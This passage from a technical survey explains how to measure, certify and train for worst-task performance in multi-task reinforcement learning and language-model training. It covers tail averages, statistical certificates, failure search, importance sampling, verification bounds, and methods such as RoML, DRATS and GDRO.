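The percentile rule's contribution is unclear. When the researchers replaced the evolving population with eight agents that didn't copy one another, the best agent's 10th percentile fell by about 20%. Removing the task filter from the full method lowered it by about 65%. Neither test included a population that competed on average score, so the 20% drop could come from losing the population rather than the percentile rule.

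### Testing agents on their own worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues use the tail average to test finished agents. Researchers in this field usually compare agents on a few dozen hand-designed levels at most, a choice that the paper calls arbitrary. Such a set also doesn't test the main claim for many training methods, which is that they produce agents that cope with the worst solvable levels. The proposed test has four steps:

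1. Draw random levels, discarding any that can't be solved, until there are 10,000 solvable ones.
2. Run the agent ten times on each level.
3. Select the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the agent again on those levels and report the average success rate of the new attempts.

The new attempts are needed because some levels land in the worst group through bad luck, so the original results would understate the agent's ability. The solvability check keeps impossible tasks out of the tail. Each agent is scored on its own worst levels, so two agents with the same tail average may fail on quite different levels.

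For the simulated robot, all the training methods had similar success rates at α = 100%, which is the ordinary average. Their success rates diverged as α shrank, and SFL, which trains on levels that the agent solves about half the time, did better than PLR, ACCEL and random training over a wide range of α. SFL also did significantly better than all three on the worst random grid mazes, and it beat PLR and random training on the worst tasks in XLand-Minigrid.

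The averages were similar because most random levels are easy and every method solved the vast majority of them. If two agents differ by 50 percentage points on their worst 1% of levels and perform equally on the rest, their averages differ by only half a percentage point. That gap is easy to miss, although it may reflect the main difference between the agents.

Rutherford and colleagues also compared methods level by level, counting, for example, how many levels one method solved 90% of the time and another solved only 40% of the time. This comparison keeps the information about individual tasks that both the tail average and XLand's sorted percentiles lose. SFL had the higher success rate on more levels, but the other methods did better on some.

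The results depended on the random generator used to create the levels. When the researchers cut the maximum number of walls in the grid mazes from 60 to 30, the methods nearly tied, even in the tail. With half as many obstacles for the robot, SFL was still clearly ahead, probably because steering around even a few obstacles is difficult. The worst 1% of easy mazes are much easier than the worst 1% of hard ones, so a tail average means little without a description of the levels used to compute it.

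Newer results suggest that a tail test doesn't always add information. Monette and colleagues ran the same test on their method, NCC, with ten training runs per method. On grid mazes, the version trained with exact regret did far better than every other method on the worst solvable levels. On XLand-Minigrid and on Craftax, a more complex game, the tail results roughly matched the ordinary ones. A tail test is most useful when ordinary scores have reached their ceiling, and scores on both these benchmarks are still well below it.

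### Percentiles when the environment is uncertain

Percentile criteria entered this field through a different problem, in which there is one real environment but its details are uncertain. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, start from the observation that designers estimate a model's parameters from data, so the chosen strategy often performs quite differently from what they expected. If the designer can say how probable each plausible model is, the problem becomes

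maximise y over policies, subject to: probability(return ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε

With ε = 0.05, the policy reaches a return of y in 95% of the plausible models, weighted by probability. This is the percentile criterion with models in place of tasks and ε in place of α. The probabilities express the designer's uncertainty, whereas in a multi-task problem they are usually the frequencies of real tasks.

Delage and Mannor show that some versions of the problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In one easier case, the transition probabilities are known and the uncertainty about the rewards is normally distributed. The return of any fixed policy is then normally distributed too, so its 5th percentile is the mean minus 1.645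 standard deviations.

For harder cases, *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) uses the worst case again, but over a limited set of models. It chooses a set that contains, say, 95% of the plausible models by probability and finds the policy with the highest minimum return over that set. The policy's return is at least this minimum in 95% of cases, so the minimum is a valid lower bound on the 5th percentile. However, the bound can be very loose. Lobo and colleagues note that the usual sets, built from statistical confidence regions, are often very large and lead to overly cautious policies. Computing the percentile criterion this way therefore brings back much of the caution of maximin, which the criterion was meant to reduce.

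Optimising their own mixture of average and tail average is also NP-hard, even when λ = 0 and only the average is left. The percentile is therefore not the only source of difficulty, because finding a single policy that does well across many models is already hard if the policy can respond only to the current state. One mathematical advantage of the tail average is that it changes smoothly enough with the scores to suit standard optimisation methods, while the percentile can jump from one score to the next when α or the task probabilities change slightly.

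### Training on the tail

Training on the minimum stalls when one impossible task is always the worst. A tail average avoids this if the tail also contains tasks that the agent can learn. Greenberg and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions,

∇ tail(θ, α) = the average of ∇ sᵢ(θ) over the worst share α of tasks

For policy P with α = 1/3, this is half the gradient for E plus half the gradient for F. The gradient for F is zero, so the agent still learns, but more slowly than it would from E alone.

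The result is less obvious than it looks, because the corresponding formula for a single task is wrong. In a single task, the tail consists of the agent's worst attempts, and changing the policy changes how often they occur. For example, a driver who stops using an icy shortcut has fewer bad trips. In a multi-task problem, the tail consists of the worst tasks, such as driving in snow, and the policy can't change how often they occur.

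This difference affects training because most modern algorithms reduce noise by comparing each return with a value network's prediction. When the tail consists of attempts, this comparison biases the gradient and can reverse its direction, but when the tail consists of tasks, the gradient stays correct on average.

The simplest method runs a batch of tasks and trains on the worst fraction α of them. At α = 5%, it discards 19 of every 20 tasks, which makes the gradient much noisier. RoML (Robust Meta RL), the main method in the paper, changes which tasks the agent attempts. After each batch, it finds roughly the worst fifth of the tasks and shifts the sampling distribution towards tasks like those. It then draws the next batch from this distribution and trains on all of it. To keep track of where the worst 5% of the original distribution begins, it gives less weight to tasks that it has made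 more common. In the ideal case, RoML uses data up to 1/α times as efficiently as the simple method, or 20 times at α = 5%.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a target either by a short bridge over an abyss or by a longer, safer path. Rain made the bridge slippery, and the amount of rain varied from task to task. VariBAD, an ordinary method, learned to use the bridge and occasionally fell. Both tail-average methods, trained with α = 1%, learned to take the longer path. RoML learned faster than the simple method, and its average return was competitive with VariBAD's.

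The other experiments used simulated robots whose target speed, mass or body shape varied between tasks. These are some of the average returns on each method's worst 5% of 1,000 test tasks:

| Robot and what varies | VariBAD | Simple tail training | RoML with VariBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, mass | 1,072 | 38 | 1,259 |
| Cheetah, body | 835 | 76 | 935 |
| Humanoid, mass | 1,283 | – | 1,378 |
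| Ant, body | 1,365 | – | 1,368 |

The simple method, which optimises the tail average directly with a gradient that is correct on average, failed in every cheetah environment, even with many more training steps. It gave a far worse tail average than ordinary training did. Greenberg and colleagues suspect that the method left too few tasks in each batch.

RoML improved the tail average in all 18 comparisons, 12 with VariBAD and 6 with another method called PEARL. Some of the gains were tiny. On the ant with a varying body, the gain was 3 points, less than the standard deviation of 4 between training runs for each method. RoML also slightly raised the ordinary average, but in only 5 of the 18 comparisons, possibly because practice on hard tasks helped with the others.

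RoML needs a known task distribution, a family of distributions to choose from, and control over which tasks the agent trains on. If every distribution in that family has a single peak, RoML can't concentrate on two separate groups of hard tasks at once, such as very light and very heavy robots. It also doesn't check whether tasks are feasible. If more than 5% of the tasks were impossible, the worst 5% would contain nothing to learn from, and RoML would sample impossible tasks more often.

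## How can a worst-task score be measured?

The five-task example gives the scores of P and Q exactly. A real tester has to estimate each score from a limited number of attempts, and has to sample the tasks if there are too many to try them all. Leaving tasks out tends to make the worst-task score look too high, while bad luck in the attempts at a task makes it look too low.

### Missed tasks and unlucky attempts

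A sample of tasks that misses the worst task overstates the worst-task score. Suppose a policy fails on a share q of tasks and the tester recognises every failure. The chance that n random tasks include no failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1% and n = 299, this is just under 5%. A tester who sees no failure in 299 random tasks can therefore be 95% confident that the policy fails on at most 1% of tasks. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 tasks, and to one in a million about 3 million. No number of random draws from a very large set can show that the policy never fails, because seeing no failures is always consistent with a small enough failure rate.

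Luck has the opposite effect, making the measured worst-task score too low. Suppose a policy's true success rate is 0.9 on each of 100 tasks, and the tester makes ten attempts at each. A given task has only a 1.3% chance of showing six or fewer successes, but there is a 72% chance that at least one of the 100 does, so the tester will probably report a worst-task score of 0.6 or less when the true score is 0.9. With 1,000 attempts per task, the lowest observed rate would usually be about 0.88. Fresh attempts on the worst-looking tasks, as in Rutherford and colleagues' test, also correct this error, but they don't measure performance on tasks outside the sample.

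### Certifying a share of tasks

Schnitzer and colleagues allow for both errors in one guarantee. The tester draws n tasks independently from the task distribution and runs the policy m times on each. For each task, the tester computes a lower bound on the policy's expected score that is wrong with probability at most β.

If attempts either succeed or fail, the method uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of β. With β = 0.0001, 900 successes in 1,000 attempts give a lower bound of about 0.86, while ten successes in ten attempts give only 0.40. For graded returns between a and b, a simple option is Hoeffding's bound:

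lower bound = average return − (b − a) · √[ ln(1/β) / (2m) ]

For returns between 0 and 1,000, this subtracts 68 points after 1,000 attempts. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the observed variance, and would subtract about 26 points if the returns had a standard deviation of 20. After 100 attempts, it would subtract more than the first bound.

The tester then sets a threshold B and counts the tasks whose lower bounds fall below it. Call this number k. The theorem states that, with confidence 1 − δ, a new task from the same distribution has an expected score of at least B with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε solves

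Pr[X ≥ K] − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = Pr[Y ≤ n − K]

Here X is the number of successes in n − k independent trials that each succeed with probability 1 − β, and Y is the number in n trials that each succeed with probability ε. K is how many of the n − k remaining lower bounds must be correct at the same time. The program tries every possible K and keeps the smallest ε. Dividing δ by n + 1 corrects for this search.

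Suppose all 250 lower bounds are above B, with β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01. Requiring all 250 to be correct gives no solution, because the chance of that is only 97.5% and the formula needs more than 99.99%. Requiring 248 works, and gives ε = 0.059. The tester can then be 99% confident that the policy scores at least B on 94% of tasks. The same calculation for other sample sizes, still with every lower bound above B, gives:

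| Tasks tested | Certified share | Certified share if the true scores were known |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79.9% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 88.2% | 95.5% |
| 250 | 94.1% | 98.2% |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 99.5% |

Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate the method with the slippery corridor. They draw 250 slip probabilities from a mixture of bell curves and make 1,000 attempts at each. Because the exact success rate is known here, they can also calculate the true share of tasks above any threshold. The certified share is always slightly below the true one.

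The same held in larger experiments, which used up to 200 tasks with 1,000 attempts each. Two of these involved simulated walking robots whose mass and size ranged from about 0.4 to 2.7 times the standard values. In another, a robot followed instructions about which coloured zones to reach or avoid. The researchers checked the certificates against ten million attempts per environment. No certificate overstated the policy's performance, and the certificates were tightest where the policy did well on most tasks.

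None of these certificates gives the minimum score across tasks. If a policy fails completely on one task in 1,000, a random sample of 250 tasks has a 78% chance of including none of the tasks it fails. The tester would then correctly certify 94% of tasks, even though the worst-task score is 0. In effect, the certificate is a lower bound on a percentile of the scores, here the 6th. It also assumes that future tasks come from the distribution the tester sampled. Schnitzer and colleagues leave changes in that distribution to future work.

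### Searching for failures

Random testing mostly samples tasks that the policy can already do. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) searched for failures directly. Each task was either a track shape for a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, or a starting pose for a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell.

A tester who knew an agent's chance of failure on every task could find a failure fastest by repeatedly running the agent on the worst task. Uesato and colleagues train a neural network to predict these chances. A typical fully trained humanoid agent failed only about once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely for the network to learn from, so they train the network on failures recorded during the agent's training, when weaker versions failed more often. To find a failure, they draw a batch of random tasks, run the agent on the one with the highest predicted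 chance of failure, and repeat until the agent fails.

| Median over five agents | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to find a failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Attempts to find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The search needed 198 times fewer attempts than random testing to find a failure in driving, and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Random testing would take about 77 hours to find one humanoid failure, while the search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network.

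Random testing also failed to separate good agents from bad ones. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed in random tests. Guided testing quickly exposed the weaker versions, and the researchers used it to select one that was over three times as reliable as the one they selected with random tests.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, predict failures by simulating the whole attempt. Their program learns from the agent's training log how the environment changes and how the agent acts, then imagines several attempts at each candidate task and estimates how likely they are to end in failure. Each search method could propose 50 tasks for a real test. These are the average numbers of new failures found:

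| Test | DreamTest | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Driving from camera images | 12.2 | 6.8 |

The humanoid difference could be chance. Random sampling found only 0.5 failures in the parking test. In the driving test, the agent failed on about 13% of logged tasks when the researchers reran them. At that rate, 50 random tasks would probably include six or seven failures, so DreamTest's advantage over random sampling is only about twofold.

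Xu and colleagues also found two flaws in earlier comparisons of search methods. Researchers had treated failures in the training log as failures of the finished agent, but in the parking test about 60% of the logged failures that were rerun turned into successes. Some searches also start from known failures and may propose them again, so Xu and colleagues counted only failures that weren't in the log.

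A search that finds a failure gives an upper bound on the worst-task score. If every attempt at a task gives the same result, one failure shows that the score on that task is 0. Otherwise the tester has to repeat the task. If the policy then succeeds in 3 of 100 fresh attempts, its worst-task score is almost certainly below 0.1, whatever it scores on the other tasks.

A search that finds no failures proves much less, because it may have missed some. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the tasks on which the agent had failed during training. For one of the five humanoid agents, this found no failures, although random testing did. The agent had learned those particular tasks but still failed on others. A network trained on weaker agents can similarly miss failures if the finished agent fails in a completely new way. The result of a search also depends heavily on the attacker used. For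 example, KataGo's patched version stopped losing to the original attacker but then lost to a new one.

### How common are rare failures?

Finding a failure doesn't show how often failures occur, and estimating a small failure rate by random testing takes many runs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot policy that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, so observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs.

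Importance sampling reduces the number of attempts needed by testing hard tasks more often and then correcting for it. Suppose icy tracks make up 1% of all tracks, and a car crashes on one in ten of them and never crashes elsewhere. Its overall crash rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 random attempts produce about one crash. If the tester makes half the tracks icy, 1,000 attempts produce about 50 crashes. Icy tracks are now 50 times as common as before, so each crash counts as 1/50. The estimate is (50 × 1/50) / 1,000, or 0.1%, with much less random error.

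Uesato and colleagues use their failure predictor to decide which tasks to test more often. To estimate the true failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, they needed 750 attempts for driving and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 11,000 and 510,000 for random testing. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than the reductions for finding a single failure, because an accurate rate requires sampling every kind of failure.

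If the tester overlooks one kind of failure, the estimated probability of failure will usually be too low. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate failure regions, where a standard method can miss the third and give a clearly biased result.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, guard against this by drawing a fixed share of tasks from the original distribution. This limits how much any one failure can count, which lets them prove an upper bound on the failure rate from a finite number of tests. In a car-following problem, the bound approached the true rate of 0.8% much faster than a bound from random tests. For a simulated quadrotor with a true failure rate of about 1.37%, a million tests gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with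 1.43% from random testing. The gain was small partly because the program's model of where failures occur missed some of them.

Failures can also be rare within a single task. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the chance that a language model produces a specified kind of output from a fixed prompt. The method alters the model's weights to make that output more common, samples from the altered model, and corrects the estimate for the alteration. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the work of altering the model. With 128 samples per estimate from a small model, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. That margin is wide, but 128 ordinary samples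 would almost certainly contain no such event.

All these methods estimate an average failure rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to estimating a worst case. It measures how likely each of 100 to 1,000 prompts is to produce an unwanted output, then forecasts the highest such probability among up to 90,000 prompts. If each prompt is a task, this forecasts the worst-task score in a much larger sample.

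The forecast assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is typically 0.1% among 100 prompts and 1% among 1,000. The negative logarithms are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is two thirds. Multiplying by two thirds twice more gives 3.1 and 2.0, so the forecast is about 5% for 10,000 prompts and 13% for 100,000.

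When Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability, and 34% were too low. They fit the trend to only the ten highest probabilities in the sample, so a few unusual prompts can change it. A rare group of prompts that behaves unlike anything in the sample wouldn't affect the trend. Even a perfect forecast would describe only the worst of 90,000 random prompts, and a worse prompt could still exist.

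### Proving a minimum

If the list of tasks is finite and short enough, the tester can try them all. The only remaining uncertainty then comes from chance variation in the results on each task. To be 95% confident about the minimum over 100 tasks, the tester can compute a lower bound for each task with β = 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The chance that any of the 100 bounds is wrong is then at most 5%, so the lowest of them is a valid lower bound on the worst-task score. With 1,000 attempts per task, Hoeffding's bound is 0.06 below the lowest observed success rate. With ten attempts per task, it is 0.62 below, which is nearly useless. If neither the policy nor the environment involves chance, one attempt per task is enough.

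Formal verification can cover infinitely many tasks by proving a property of the policy for a whole region of inputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. A verifier tries to prove that the policy never drives forward for any sensor reading within a set distance of the expected one. Some verifiers search for a reading that violates the property. Others calculate a range that must contain all the network's possible outputs for the region, and if no unsafe action falls in that range, the property holds. If the range is too wide to settle the question, the verifier splits the region into smaller pieces and tries again.

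A worst-task score depends on whole attempts, so a proof about one decision isn't enough to establish it. The proof must show that the policy never reaches a collision from any starting state in a given set. If each starting state is a task and success means avoiding collisions, the worst-task score is 1. Such a proof needs a model of the environment, and it applies to the real environment only if the model is accurate or errs on the cautious side. The calculated range of possible states also tends to widen with every step.

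Even the one-step problem is NP-hard, and Marzari and colleagues call scale the main bottleneck for longer proofs. In one benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find every unsafe input. An approximate method took 13 seconds but found only 91% of the unsafe region, and the worst task could be in the 9% it missed. Verifying policies with memory is still an open problem, which is a serious gap because a policy often needs memory to identify its task.

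The tester can also prove a minimum from a sample of tasks if there is a known limit on how much the score can differ between similar ones. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove such a limit for a policy that behaves the same way in two environments. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most e, and the probabilities of the next state differ by at most d in total, counting each shift of probability once. The policy's expected returns then differ by at most

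1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e) / (1 − γ(1 − d))

The proof tracks how much the two environments' distributions over states still overlap. At least a share 1 − d of the overlap remains after each step, so at least (1 − d)ᵗ remains after t steps. Lobel and Parr construct two environments whose returns differ by the full amount the bound allows, so no tighter general bound is possible. With identical rewards and d = 0.01, the returns can differ by 8% of the maximum if γ = 0.9, and by 50% if γ = 0.99.

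In the five-step corridor, the same reasoning shows that changing the slip probability by d changes the success rate by at most 1 − (1 − d)⁵. Suppose the slip probability can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the tester knows the exact success rate at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.5. Every other slip probability in the range is within 0.005 of a tested one, so the success rates at the two differ by less than 0.025. The lowest tested rate is 0.031, so no corridor in the range can have a success rate below 0.006. A finer grid would bring this lower bound closer to the true minimum of 0.031.

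That grid has 51 tasks because only one setting varies. A grid with six settings and 51 values of each would have over 17 billion. If the policy receives the settings as an input, its behaviour can also change from task to task, and the limit has to account for that.

Lobel and Parr's limit is also of little use for many simulated robots. If the physics is deterministic, a slightly heavier robot usually ends up in a slightly different position after each step, so the two distributions of positions don't overlap. A proof for such robots has to use the distance between the positions instead. *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (2025) derives such a limit for robot locomotion, provided that γ(1 + L) < 1, where L measures how sensitive the robot's motion is. With γ = 0.99, L has to be below about 0.01. When objects touch, there may be no such limit. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022)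 notes that grazing contacts make the dynamics discontinuous. A foot that just clears one step may catch on a step a fraction of a millimetre higher, so testing a grid of heights can't rule out a fall at a height in between.

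## Does training for the worst task produce better agents?

A trainer can give an agent more practice on the tasks where it currently scores worst. In most published experiments, this raises the worst-task score. It can also raise the average score, mainly when the agent had been training too much on tasks it had already learned. The average tends to fall when no single policy can do well on every task.

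### A game over training time

Training for the worst task is Wald's game played over many rounds. One side improves the policy, and the other decides how much of the training each task gets. A round has three steps:

1. The agent practises on tasks drawn according to their current shares and updates its policy.
2. The program estimates the new policy's score on each task.
3. The program raises the shares of the tasks with low scores and lowers the others.

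PAIRED's adversary builds new tasks, but here the list is fixed and the adversary only chooses how often each task comes up.

The strict rule gives all the training to the current worst task. Corrado and colleagues give three reasons to avoid this. The worst task keeps changing, so the direction of training changes abruptly, which is known to cause instability. Training on one task does not guarantee progress on the others, which wastes data if the tasks share skills. The program also still needs estimates of the policy's score on every task, and these become unreliable for tasks the agent rarely attempts.

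### Smoothing the weights

Corrado and colleagues' method, DRATS (Distributionally Robust Adaptive Task Sampling), starts from a target return for every task. The return gap on task i is

gᵢ = (target − return) / (target − random return)

and it counts as 0 once the policy reaches the target. A gap of 1 means that the policy does no better than chance. If the target is the best achievable return, the gap is a normalised regret.

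The adversary then chooses the shares q₁, …, qₖ that maximise

Σ qᵢ·gᵢ − (1/η) · Σ qᵢ·log(k·qᵢ)

The second sum penalises uneven shares, as the entropy term in NCC does, and a larger η weakens the penalty. The best shares have the same form as NCC's, with η in place of 1/β:

qᵢ = exp(η·gᵢ) / [exp(η·g₁) + … + exp(η·gₖ)]

Take three tasks with gaps of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With η = 2, the exponentials are 1.22, 2.72 and 6.05, which add up to 9.99, so the shares are about 12%, 27% and 61%. Other values of η give:

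| Gap | η = 0 | η = 2 | η = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 27% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 61% | 96% |

DRATS moves only part of the way to these shares in each round. In the robot experiments, each new share is proportional to the square root of the product of the old share and the formula's share. If the three tasks started with equal shares, they would get 21%, 32% and 47% after one round. Every task keeps at least a quarter of an equal share, or 2.5% if there are ten tasks.

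Small steps matter most when the agent makes few attempts per round. A solved task gets a small share of the attempts, so a small batch may not include it. The program then records a return of zero, treats the task as unsolved, and moves training back to it.

Smoothing also changes what training optimises. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, show that an adversary of this kind replaces the largest loss with a soft maximum. For gaps, this is

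(1/η) · log [exp(η·g₁) + … + exp(η·gₖ)]

which is never below the largest gap and never more than log(k)/η above it. In the example with η = 2, the soft maximum is 1.15 and the largest gap is 0.9. Its gradient is the average of the tasks' gradients, weighted by their shares, so every task contributes something to each update.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Corrado and colleagues prove that DRATS comes close to the best possible worst-case gap. Average each task's gap over T rounds and take the largest of these averages. It exceeds the smallest achievable worst-case gap by at most

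log(k)/η + [G·√(2·log k) + C] / √T

Here G is an upper bound on the size of the adversary's gradient, and C depends on how well the agent's learning algorithm handles changing shares. The first term comes from smoothing and stays the same however long training lasts. The second term shrinks with training, and halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

To bring the total down to ε, the theorem sets η = 2·log(k)/ε, which is about 46 for ten tasks and ε = 0.1. The experiments used much lower values, 8 for the ten-task version of Meta-World and 3 for the 50-task version. With these values, the first term is 0.29 for ten tasks and 1.30 for 50. A normalised gap is at most 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for 50 tasks.

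The proof also assumes that the agent does nearly as well over all of training as the best fixed policy would have, whatever shares the adversary picks. Panaganti and colleagues prove a similar theorem for convex losses and note that neural networks violate its assumptions. The experiments are therefore better evidence for DRATS than its theorem is.

### DRATS on robots

Corrado and colleagues compared DRATS with equal sampling and three other rules for choosing tasks. Each agent used one policy for all the tasks in a benchmark and received a label identifying the current task.

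Every method did about equally well on the four easier of six robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The methods differed on Ant, which only DRATS solved, and on Humanoid. The two rival rules that gave Humanoid 25% to 35% of the training solved it, while equal sampling and a rule that favours fast-improving tasks gave it at most 17% and learned more slowly. The rule favouring fast-improving tasks moved training away from Humanoid because progress there was slow, even though the task was far from solved.

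Of the ten Meta-World tasks, the hard ones were pushing an object, picking one up and placing it, and inserting a peg. After 6 million steps, DRATS had higher returns on these tasks than equal sampling had at the end of training. On the 50-task version, DRATS gave hard tasks such as disassembling an object two to three times as much training as the other methods did, and earned much higher returns on them.

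DRATS had the highest average return on all three benchmarks, and the gains came from the worst tasks. As in the cooking game, training on an equal mixture of tasks did not reach the best possible average.

### Why both scores can rise

Suppose an agent needs 10 million steps to learn an easy task and 50 million to learn a hard one, its score on each rises steadily from 0 to 1, and practice on one task doesn't help with the other. With 30 million steps in total, the developer could divide them in these ways:

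| Steps on easy task | Steps on hard task | Easy score | Hard score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 15 million | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 10 million | 20 million | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 5 million | 25 million | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

An equal split wastes 5 million steps on a task the agent has already learned. Moving them to the hard task raises both the average and the worst-task score. Moving another 5 million raises the worst-task score to 0.5, the highest possible with this budget, but lowers the average by 0.2. With 60 million steps, the agent could learn both tasks completely, which would maximize both scores.

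A test by Corrado and colleagues on four small grid tasks, with increasingly long routes to the goal, supports this explanation. To estimate the gradient equally well on each task, the agent needed data in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 4. They also tested a version of DRATS that sampled the tasks equally and multiplied each task's effect on the policy by its share. This version has the same objective as DRATS but learned much more slowly, and was slower even than ordinary equal-weight training. In this test, the benefit came from extra practice on the hard tasks, and giving them extra weight without that practice slowed learning.

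DRATS was the fastest method on the four grid tasks whether they shared a network or had separate ones, so its advantage doesn't depend on skills carrying over from one task to another. Setting η = 8 worked best, though values from 2 to 16 gave nearly identical results. Larger values slowed learning on the easier tasks.

### What an impossible task would do to the shares

Setting targets this way assumes that the agent can reach them. On Meta-World, every target starts at 5,000, the highest return the reward function allows. It drops to the best return seen so far only after the agent succeeds in more than half its attempts. The agent would never succeed that often on an impossible task, so the gap would stay near 1 throughout training.

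Suppose one of ten tasks is impossible and the agent has learned the other nine, so their gaps are close to 0. With η = 8, the formula gives the impossible task 99.7% of the training. The minimum share reserves 2.5% for each of the other nine, which still leaves 77.5% for a task the agent can't learn anything from. With 50 tasks and η = 3, one impossible task would get about 29%. Smoothing and the minimum share would keep the agent learning, but it would need much more data.

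There is no definition of success for the MuJoCo robots, so the target is always the best return so far. If every attempt at an impossible task earned exactly the random return, the gap would be undefined. Corrado and colleagues didn't test impossible tasks. They suggest that users lower some targets if the tasks conflict.

### Language models: both scores rise, then one falls

The strict rule also worked badly when Ramesh and colleagues trained a language model on arithmetic, logic and pattern puzzles. Their remedy, MT-GRPO, gives more weight to tasks with a low value of

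recent improvement + λ · reward

A task with a low but quickly improving score therefore gets less weight than a task with the same score and no improvement. As λ grows, the rule approaches strict worst-task training.

With three tasks, MT-GRPO's worst-task accuracy was at least 6 percentage points above that of every other method, and its average accuracy was higher too. As in the robot experiments, the other methods wasted training on a task the model was already good at, in this case the arithmetic puzzles, with little further gain.

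A second experiment used easy, medium and hard versions of each puzzle, making nine tasks. At λ = 1.2, worst-task accuracy was 16 points higher than with ordinary GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, a GRPO variant that replaces problems on which every attempt gets the same reward. But average accuracy fell as λ increased, because the gains became concentrated on the hard logic puzzles. At low values of λ, the model did better than DAPO on hard tasks and worse on easy ones.

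Training on one kind of puzzle at a time gave a worst-task accuracy of 41.1% in the best run, compared with 46.3% for MT-GRPO. Models trained this way tended to forget the puzzles they had learned first.

### Grouping problems by difficulty

Panaganti and colleagues, at Tencent, apply worst-case training to mathematics problems that lack useful task labels. Their method, Prompt-GDRO, groups problems by how often the model gets at least one correct answer in eight attempts. Problems change groups as the model improves, but only when their success rate has clearly crossed a boundary. The method weights each problem's effect on training by an amount that grows exponentially with the running average of its group's loss. It averages within groups so that a common type of easy problem can't outweigh a rare type of hard one.

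In a small study on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, the model's accuracy on its worst group was 33.9% with GRPO and 39.6% with the new method. A simpler version reached 37.7%, but its weights collapsed onto about 12 groups, while the new method kept using about 24.

The figures for average accuracy and the worst-group result come from different runs, so they don't show that a single model improved on both. For average accuracy, the researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 model on about 14,000 problems. At the best point in each run, average accuracy was higher than with GRPO on all six benchmarks at all three sizes. On MATH 500, a subset of MATH, it rose from 50.6% to 63.2% for the smallest model and from 73.5% to 76.2% for the largest. Some other gains were tiny, such as 14.56% to 14.61% on one benchmark.

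The method may also have good averages because it focuses less on the worst groups than its name suggests. Late in training, most of the weight was on groups in which the model found a correct answer 60% to 90% of the time, well above the worst groups. This is probably because the loss that sets the weights is close to zero when every attempt at a problem fails, so problems the model can't solve get little weight.

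A second method, Rollout-GDRO, varies the number of attempts per problem between 2 and 12, with an average of 4, and leaves the weights unchanged. According to the theory behind it, attempts should be proportional to the square root of the noise variance in a group's gradient, so a group with four times the variance should get twice as many attempts. Rollout-GDRO raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts by about 9% to 11% relative to GRPO's share, while Prompt-GDRO raised it by 9% to 13%. As with DRATS, much of the benefit seems to come from allocating a fixed budget better.

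### Uncertain dynamics and excessive caution

Older work on robust Markov decision processes applies maximin to an uncertainty set of transition probabilities for a single environment. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) credits this formulation to two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

If the set is defined separately for each state and action, dynamic programming can solve the problem with the update

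V(s) = max over actions a of min over P of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′) · V(s′) ]

where V(s) is the guaranteed return from state s and P gives the chances of each next state s′. The minimum inside the formula makes the policy cautious, because it picks the worst probabilities afresh at every step, even if no single environment combines them.

Suppose a robot has to climb a slope and then cross a windy bridge, carrying a load of unknown weight. With a heavy load, it climbs the slope half the time and always crosses the bridge. With a light load, it always climbs the slope and crosses the bridge half the time, so its chance of success is 50% with either load. The update assumes a heavy load on the slope and a light one on the bridge, which gives 25%. If another route works 40% of the time with any load, the robust policy takes it, although the first route is better in every possible environment.

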